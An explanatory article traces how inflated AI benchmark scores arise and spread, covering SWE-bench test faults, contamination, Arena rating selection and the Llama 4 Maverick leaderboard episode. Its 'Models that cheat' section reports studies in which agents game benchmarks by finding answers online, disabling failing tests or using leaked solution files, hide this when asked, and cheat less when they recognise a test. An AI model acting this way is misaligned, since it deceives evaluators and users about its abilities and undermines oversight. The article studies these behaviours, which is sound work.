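# How an inflated AI benchmark score spreads from the developer to leaderboards, the press, buyers and policy

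## What is a benchmark number, and who passes it on?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a grading rule, that people use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, hold a conversation or write software. When a company finishes a new model, it runs the model on several benchmarks and publishes the scores, which other people then repeat. In December 2023, Google's chief executive announced that a version of Gemini had scored 90.0% on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) benchmark. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon quoted a score of about 82 for Meta's Llama.

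The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, a 2024 investigation that reported both claims, describes MMLU as a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from physics to accounting. The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A reader who sees 90% will imagine a model that knows physics and accounting, but that is justified only if the model worked the answers out under conditions similar to those the reader has in mind. A score is inflated when the model has less ability than people take the score to show, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone intended it.

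### From a bug report to a percentage

Coding tasks show most clearly how a benchmark works, because software can do the grading. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from GitHub, the website where programmers keep shared code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They made tasks from the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that fixed a reported problem, and that came with a test which failed before the change and passed after it.

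One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that a function named kernS, which turns typed text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The example appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), in which the company behind ChatGPT announced a cleaned-up subset of the benchmark. The grading goes like this:

1. The model receives the text of the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests.
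2. The model edits the code. Its edit takes the form of a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.
3. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Those in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it; here, the new test checks that kernS turns (2*x)/(x-1) into the right expression. Those in the second group passed both before and after, and they catch a repair that breaks something else.
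4. If every test in both groups passes, the task counts as resolved. If any test fails, the model gets nothing for it, however close it came.

The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, resolved 1.96%, or 45 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's subset of 500 tasks, the company's GPT-4o model resolved 33.2%, or 166 tasks, in 2024. Each task in that subset counts for 0.2 percentage points. These are early figures. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several successors with harder and longer tasks, including SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer.

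A task counts as resolved when its tests pass, but passing doesn't guarantee that the fault is fixed. The SymPy bug report includes the exact expression that the new test checks, so a patch could pass that check by handling this one input as a special case and leaving the underlying fault in place. Tests can also reject correct fixes. A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn requires the repaired code to issue a warning in exact words that appear nowhere in the bug report. OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. The company concedes that the filter was probably too strict, since a single reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task.

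A score also depends on the harness, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the number of tries the model gets and the software that connects all this to the test. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 had scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, depending on the harness. That is a range of roughly 8 to 85 tasks. So "GPT-4 scores 28.3%" is incomplete without its qualifier, the words that limit a score by naming the model version, the harness or the subset of tasks.

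### Ratings from votes

Conversation can't be scored by running a test suite, so the best-known number for chat comes from people's preferences. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented a website where a visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. The visitor can also declare a tie or, since shortly after the launch, say that both answers are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

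To turn votes into a ranking, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. If D is the gap, the expected win rate of the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. Take a gap of 100 points. The exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should take about 64% of the votes. (It might win 54 out of 100, tie 20 and lose 26.) This is close to a real case. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude-2.1 at 1118. One place below Claude-2.1 stood a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo at 1112, and a gap of six points means an expected win rate of about 51%. Two models can sit on different rungs of the table and be very nearly a coin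 toss apart.

In the same update, LMSYS switched from chess-style ratings to the Bradley–Terry model, which takes all the votes at once and finds the ratings that would have made those votes most probable. Chess ratings change after every game and give more weight to recent games, because players improve. A fixed version of a model does not improve, so the order of the votes should not matter. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics, with e in place of 10 and without the 400 in the formula, which changes only the units.

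Only the differences between ratings matter in this system. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating doesn't show whether a model's answers are good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please, but a ranking based only on comparisons between models could not show this.

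### Contamination, gaming and honest mistakes

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is at risk by design because its tasks are on public web pages along with the human-written fixes, and OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text have probably been trained on them. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing models' results on tasks from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 did worse on the newer tasks, but they ran it on only a quarter of the benchmark because of budget limits.

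Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the blogger Willison (2025) gives the example of bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which tend to win votes on Arena even when the model is no better. A developer can also test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises at length.

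Other scores are too high by accident, because test questions can slip into training data unnoticed. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that the US standards agency, NIST, began in July 2026 to guard against this, using test data that developers never see. Some cases are harder to classify, because the model itself games the benchmark and its developer may not know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of models that search for the answers online, disable the tests they are failing or find a solution file left in the test environment.

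Whether anyone meant to inflate a score matters for assigning blame but doesn't affect how the score spreads. A score of 70% in a table looks the same whether the developer cheated, the model cheated or the grading software had a bug, so people copy it in all three cases.

Most scores circulating at a model's launch are self-reported, meaning that the model's developer measured and published them. A rerun, in which someone else tests the same model again, can expose a harness that inflated the score, a lucky result picked from many tries, or a released model that differs from the tested one. Reruns are much less effective against contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will get an inflated score again if the rerun uses the same tasks.

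The way evaluators check their own work is a second weakness. The Network advises them to confirm on a small trial set that their results broadly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible because a hosting company may serve a model in a degraded state, for example through a faulty configuration, and the evaluator would otherwise blame the model. But when the developer's score is the only one published, evaluators have to check their rerun against the same score the rerun is meant to test, so an evaluator who gets a lower number has reason to suspect the rerun first.

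### The route

A developer tests its model and reports the score in the model card and launch post. The score then passes to leaderboards and indices, the press, buyers and investors, and policy and safety documents. This order is simplified, because reporters also quote launch posts directly, and a developer's safety staff may use a score before anyone outside the company has seen it.

The developer's researchers want to know whether the new model is better than the last one. Their employer also wants a figure that will impress consumers, investors and fellow researchers, as The Markup put it. The developer is better placed to check the number than anyone who later repeats it, because only the developer has the training data, the record of every run and the versions it decided not to release.

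In a model card, which some companies call a system card, a developer describes a model and reports its test results. The launch post is the public announcement, usually with a table of headline scores. The people who write these documents want a clear and favourable comparison with rivals. They can ask a colleague how a figure was produced, but their readers have only the published text.

A leaderboard ranks models on one or more benchmarks; a composite index combines several scores into one figure. Their operators want a list that is complete, current and trusted. They may also have customers among the companies they rank. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site supports itself by selling evaluations to AI labs, businesses and software developers. An operator that runs its own measurements can check more than one that copies self-reported scores into a table. Arena measures models itself,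 and its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model's score appears. But when Arena lists a model before its public release, it relies on the developer's written assurance that the public will get the identical model, and removes the score if it finds otherwise.

Journalists want a comparison that readers will grasp, and they want it on launch day. A newsroom could in principle rerun a public benchmark on any model open to the public, but that takes skill, and Jimenez and colleagues warned that a full run of SWE-bench could be slow and expensive. Reading the test is cheaper. The Markup did so and found that many popular benchmarks were years old and drew on amateur websites.

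Buyers want to know which model to pay for, and investors want to know which company to back. Chen and colleagues write that buyers choose models from public leaderboards, and Willison writes that "billions of dollars of investment" now depend on Arena scores, but neither offers a measurement. A buyer with enough time and staff can try the model on its own work, which is a better check than any rerun of a benchmark. An investor can try the model too, but will learn little about how the company compares with its rivals, which the published tables appear to show.

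Officials and safety teams want evidence about what a model can do before they buy, regulate or release it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. OpenAI made SWE-bench one of the measures in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, a high score is a reason for caution. In 2024 OpenAI said it was concerned that the original benchmark underestimated its models. A developer's own safety team can inspect everything and government institutes can run their own tests, but an official who can do neither has to take the number from whoever published it.

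## How does a score end up higher than the ability behind it?

A score is usually inflated, if at all, before anyone outside the developer sees it. The training data may have contained the answers, the tests may accept bad work, the developer may have reported the best of many measurements, or the model may have cheated.

### Answers the model has already seen

Suppose a model can solve a share p of a benchmark's tasks by its own ability, and has memorised the answers to a share c of them. It gets every memorised task right. On the remaining share, 1 − c, it succeeds at its usual rate p. Its score is therefore

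c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

If a model can solve 60% of the tasks without memorisation (p = 0.60) and has memorised a quarter of the benchmark (c = 0.25), it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. Memorisation adds ten points rather than twenty-five, because the model would have solved 60% of the memorised tasks anyway.

The gain, c(1 − p), is largest for weak models. With the same c of 0.25, a model that can solve 20% of the tasks scores 40%, while one that can solve 90% scores 92.5%. Contamination therefore makes a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is. It can also reverse a ranking, as when the contaminated model that scores 0.70 outranks an uncontaminated one whose true ability is 0.68.

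The formula assumes that the memorised tasks are as hard as the rest, and the score depends heavily on that assumption. The score doesn't change if the model has memorised only tasks it could solve anyway, but it rises by the full 25 points, to 0.85, if the model has memorised only tasks it would otherwise fail. Models also often memorise only fragments, such as a function name or a line from release notes, which raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

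In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published SWE-bench Verified 18 months earlier, advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and unfair tests. To look for contamination, the company used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the task description, the human-written fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns per task to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained.

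All three models reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a task from Django, a web framework, when given a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to an astronomy library word for word, including the programmer's comment. Gemini reproduced a task's fix or wording when given only the task's identification number.

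A questioner that holds the answers can accidentally reveal them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the published examples. This is good evidence that the models had memorised tasks. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised, so we have no value for c in the formula and can't calculate a corrected score.

The closest available measure of the effect's size is a count for one model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the information given. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but an effect of this size could account for as much as half a year of apparent progress.

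### Tests that reject good work and tests that accept bad work

Those tasks were nearly impossible because of their tests. OpenAI had picked out 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a separate team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

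- In 49 tasks the tests insisted on details of the code that the description never mentioned. One task, from a tool called pylint, fails any repair that lacks a function named get_annotation, a name that appears only in the human fix and its tests.
- In 26 tasks the tests checked for extra features. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three.
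- The other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Tests that are too strict lower scores, but they also increase the advantage a contaminated model has over an equally able uncontaminated one. An able programmer who has never seen the pylint fix will probably choose another function name and fail, while a model that has memorized the name will pass. One Django task requires a parameter called edit_only, which its description doesn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. In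 the formula, p is close to zero on such tasks, so each one the model has memorized adds almost a full task to its score.

Tests can also be too lenient and let an incomplete repair pass. If a model can correctly solve 60% of tasks, but a quarter of the tests reject every correct repair and another 9% accept anything, its score will be 0.60 − (0.25 × 0.60) + (0.09 × 0.40) = 0.486. The first fault lowers the score and the second raises it, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how large each effect is.

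Both faults turned up in SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor that OpenAI had recommended in February. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and that the company then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers assessed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%.

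The two reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). The other main faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

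The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Without the tasks that the engineers judged broken, only 482 remain, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they judged broken. Lenient tests can explain at most 69 of those passes, which leaves at least 36 on tasks whose main fault was something else. The agents' lower counts leave about 26. A model could pass such tasks by working out a missing requirement from the surrounding code or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

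Much of the trouble arises because both benchmarks took their tests from real software projects. A programmer writes such a test to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues who know what the change should look like. The test didn't need to accept every other correct solution.

### The best of many tries

A developer can also get an inflated score from a clean benchmark with perfect grading, simply by measuring often enough. Two measurements of the same model rarely agree exactly, because the model's answers vary from run to run and because, on Arena, different people vote. Say that each measurement equals the model's true level μ plus a random error, and that σ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of that error. A developer who publishes a single measurement will be right on average. One who takes N measurements and publishes the highest will, on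 average, publish

μ + m(N) × σ

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Raising Φ(x) to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the other draws fall below x, making x the highest. Most of the advantage comes from the first few tries, since m(N) is about 0.56 for two tries, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

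If a model solves 60% of a 500-task benchmark, the standard deviation of its score between runs is at most √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The best of ten runs would then be up to 3.4 points too high on average, with no improvement in the model.

The evidence that developers test many variants comes mainly from *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of its researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena. The paper combined data on about two million votes with samples the researchers collected from the site between January and March 2025. It identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. It found 16 more from Meta on Arena's vision leaderboard. It found none from academic labs.

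The size of the gain from those tries is harder to estimate. Using simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in its summary of findings, and at about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text. Each figure depends on how widely the simulated scores spread. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten tries needs a standard deviation of about 65 points, while 50 points from 20 tries needs only about 27. LMArena, which operates Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The objection is a good one, because the simulation can't show how much selection raises a score on the real site. It shows only that selection raises a score, which follows from the mathematics anyway. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a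 standard deviation of about five.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real leaderboard without telling LMArena that they matched. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, but the complaint still stands, because a developer exploits ordinary noise by picking the highest score. Each copy's rating had a margin of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error (σ) was about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With the same σ, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. That would raise its expected win rate only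 from 50% to 53%, but could move it up several places in a crowded table. LMArena's figure is lower largely because it assumes a smaller error, which is what more votes would produce. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many votes each variant has when the developer chooses.

### Luck or a better model?

Variants usually differ, so a developer that tests ten may well find that one is better. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any sizeable gain in score must come from real improvement.

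The two effects can be separated. Let the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of τ around the average μ, and let σ be the measurement error as before. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the expected score of the winner is

μ + m(N) × √(τ² + σ²)

A fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over μ is real, and the rest is luck. Suppose there are 10 variants (N = 10), and both the spread in their true abilities (τ) and the measurement error (σ) are 10 points. The winner scores about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points reflect real ability, and the other 11 will disappear when someone measures the winner again. The share due to luck ranges from zero when the measurement is exact to the whole lead when the variants are identical.

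In a second experiment, Cohere researchers submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap probably reflects both chance and a real difference between the versions, but two scores can't show how much each contributed.

New votes on Arena reduce the part of a model's lead that came from luck. If a variant won its place with 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, that part falls by half, and it keeps shrinking with further votes. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release. This works only if the public model is the one that won the earlier votes, and the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was not. A self-reported score on a fixed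 set of tasks gets no new votes, so the luck stays in it until someone reruns the test.

A model can also do better on Arena without being better in general. If a variant wins votes by its style, collecting more votes won't reveal that. Developers can also train models to do well on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data that Arena's visitors generated, while 83 models whose trained parameters are public received about 30% between them. In one of the paper's experiments, raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure any gain in human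 votes. The result does suggest that a model can learn to suit a kind of test without memorising its answers.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers inferred from the uneven numbers that only some developers knew about the option. Use could have been very uneven even if every developer had the same permission, and neither side showed what the smaller labs had been told.

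The best-of-N formula assumes independent errors. That is reasonable for Arena, where different people judge each variant, but less so for a fixed benchmark, where closely related variants tend to fail the same questions. Questions that happen to suit one variant then tend to suit the others too, so choosing the highest score gains less. If the scores of every pair of variants have correlation ρ, the expected gain shrinks to m(N) × σ × √(1 − ρ). For 27 variants and a correlation of 0.56, it falls from 2.0 standard deviations to 1.3.

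In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) analyzed this effect for someone who sees only the published winner. Under the correlations they tried, 27 related variants require the same correction as between five and 19 independent ones. An outsider knows neither the number of variants nor their correlation, so Yang and Chen calculated how many hidden tries a published lead could withstand at each possible correlation.

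They then applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of publicly available models, and examined 394 pairs of adjacent models from different developers. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested only one variant. Hidden selection hardly matters in those cases because the order was already close to arbitrary. The model in first place did have a convincing lead by the ordinary test. But if it was the best of 27 variants, its lead would remain convincing only if the variants' scores correlated at about 0.69 or more, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates.

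The right correlation is hard to determine even with all the data. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.90, 0.46 or 0.92, depending on how they combined the benchmarks and whether they treated single questions or whole subjects as the random element. They do not claim that any developer on that leaderboard ran hidden tests. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena.

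### Models that cheat

Many benchmarks now test agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can reach the right answer in a way the task was meant to rule out, and the grading software will usually count it as a success.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often this happens. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions: one that did not mention cheating, one that forbade it, and one that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a human reviewer settled the cases still in dispute.

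| Instructions | Valid runs | Passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 506 | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) |
| Cheating forbidden | 483 | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) |
| Forbidden, with a threat of failure | 506 | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) |

When the models were told nothing about cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but GPT-5.5 passed 15 without cheating and Claude Opus 4.8 only eight. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two honestly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as a score inflated fivefold.

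That description is probably too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. In the same study, once the instructions forbade cheating, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks honestly and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20. Claude's original 19 passes were therefore a poor record of how it had worked, but they did not obviously overstate its ability. Across all the models, honest passes rose to between 34% and 36% of runs under those instructions. If that range is closer to the models' true ability, the original 41.5% was about six or seven points too high, not the 15 that the first row of the table suggests. Each model had only one run per task under each set of instructions, so the figures for individual models are rough.

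Earlier estimates were far lower. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, ran the 40 Cybench tasks and found three cases of cheating by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other models it tested. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that this is about 0.3% of runs. They also cite an audit called Meerkat, which found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. They attribute the gap to the fact that they defined cheating more broadly, counted failed attempts, and gave no warning in their first set of runs. Counting failed attempts can't explain the difference from Meerkat, though, since the 37.1% also covers only successful runs. CAISI also tested mostly older models, and the newer ones may have cheated more.

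A cheating rate depends heavily on what the model has been told. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of the Dreadnode tasks with no warning, on 30.4% when the instructions forbade it, and on 8.7% under threat of failure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the same model had a rate of 14.1% in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five models in those tests tried to cheat, and CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that they "did not reliably report this behavior when asked".

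The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, had to make this choice for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model on METR's standard harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The scoring rule alone thus changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR declined to treat any of the three results as a robust measurement.

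Some of the newest models cheat much less. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, against 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The improvement is uneven. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The samples are also small, so the uncertainty ranges are wide, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

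A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on a single task, which it describes as very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a benchmark, its score there will be less inflated by cheating, but it could still take shortcuts in its users' work.

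## What happened to Llama 4 Maverick's score of 1417?

Llama 4 Maverick's best-known score belonged to a different version of the model from the one the public could download. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Maverick for anyone to download and announced that a version of it had a rating of 1417 on Arena (LMArena at the time), in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Arena tested the public version a few days later, it came 32nd.

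### Where Meta put the qualifier

Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), opens with five bullet points. In the third, Meta credits Maverick with the best performance for its cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta thus disclosed that the version was experimental in the same sentence as the score. But that sentence promotes Maverick's value for money, and two bullet points later Meta invites readers to download Maverick. The post never says that the experimental version isn't part of the download, and it doesn't mention LMArena again.

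"Chat version" is also a confusing phrase. Developers commonly train a general model first and then adapt it for conversation, so a chat version can sound like the ordinary product. Further down, Meta describes Maverick itself as its "workhorse model for general assistant and chat use cases". Only the word "experimental" distinguishes the two versions, and at least one launch text omitted it. *Notes on Llama 4* (2025), a post on the software company Composio's blog, quotes Meta as advertising "a chat version scoring ELO of 1417". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, however, kept the full phrase in a launch post that Willison copied out.

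Meta also published a chart of the result with small print at the bottom. Nathan Lambert reproduced the chart in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) and told readers to look at the small print. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes Meta's materials describing the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". This is more useful than "experimental" because it describes what Meta had changed.

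### What the first reports said

Some early reports stayed close to Meta's wording, including iClarified's *Meta Launches New Llama 4 Herd AI Models* and an article by the French AI news site ActuIA. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* reworded Meta's sentence. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) reported Maverick's place on the leaderboard.

| Report | What it said about Maverick on Arena | Qualifier |
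|---|---|---|
| iClarified | An "experimental chat version" scored 1417 | Kept |
| ActuIA | An "experimental chat version" scored 1417 | Kept |
| Beebom | Maverick scored 1417 and took second place | Dropped |
| Willison | Maverick was in second place | Missing at first, then added in an update |

Beebom reported in a headline that Llama 4 beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on LMArena. It called the score impressive for a model that uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. A reader would naturally conclude that the model they could download was this efficient and this good.

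Willison regularly writes about new models, but he missed the qualifier both in Meta's post and on the leaderboard, which listed the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Maverick's second-place ranking "really impressed me", he told The Verge, "and I'm kicking myself for not reading the small print."

Keeping the qualifier didn't help readers much either, because someone who reads that an experimental chat version scored 1417 still doesn't know whether the public version is the same, better or worse. Some outlets avoided the problem by leading with something else. Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* began with the release and then quoted Meta's description of the models as its "most advanced models yet", which is clearly a company's praise for its own product.

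### How people found out

The two versions behaved differently, and users noticed within two days. Lambert wrote on 7 April that many people had found Llama 4 "drastically different" on Arena, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The Arena version wrote longer answers and used more emojis. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Composio, compared its answers with the released model's and found that they "aren't close". Other researchers found the explanation in Meta's documentation. The Verge credits the news site TechCrunch with reporting it first.

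The score of 1417 was a real measurement of how often Arena voters preferred the experimental version, so Lambert's description of the results as "fake" is too strong. The score was inflated only if taken as a rating of the Maverick that Meta had released. Lambert preferred the released version, which he found "quite smart" with "a reasonable tone", and thought the Arena version's juvenile character was hurting Llama 4's reputation.

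In a statement that Willison (2025) recorded on 8 April, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to suit human preferences. Arena promised to update its policies and to test the version that people could download from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the questions, answers and votes, so outsiders could read the winning answers.

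Arena already had a "style control" option, which accounts for the length and formatting of answers when converting votes into ratings, so a model gets less credit for wins that these features would predict. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place with style control on.

Arena later also adjusted its rankings for emojis and tone, and the experimental version again ranked lower than it did without any adjustment. In that analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena cautioned that these are correlations, since cheerful answers may also be better ones. Still, the pattern fits Meta's statement that it had tuned the model for conversation.

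### Had Meta broken the rules?

The Verge reported that Meta hadn't explicitly broken Arena's rules. In *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, heise online also reported that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled the entry as experimental.

But the policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could download, reach through an API or use as a service. Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." If nobody else outside Arena could use it either, the model shouldn't have been on the public leaderboard under that policy.

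Meta may have reasoned that the experimental model counted as public because it was a version of Maverick, which was public. Arena said only that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It didn't mention that Arena itself had listed a model with "Experimental" in its name. Some weeks later, in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena wrote that it had "always been our policy to only publish the results for publicly available models", which is hard to reconcile with the 1417 entry.

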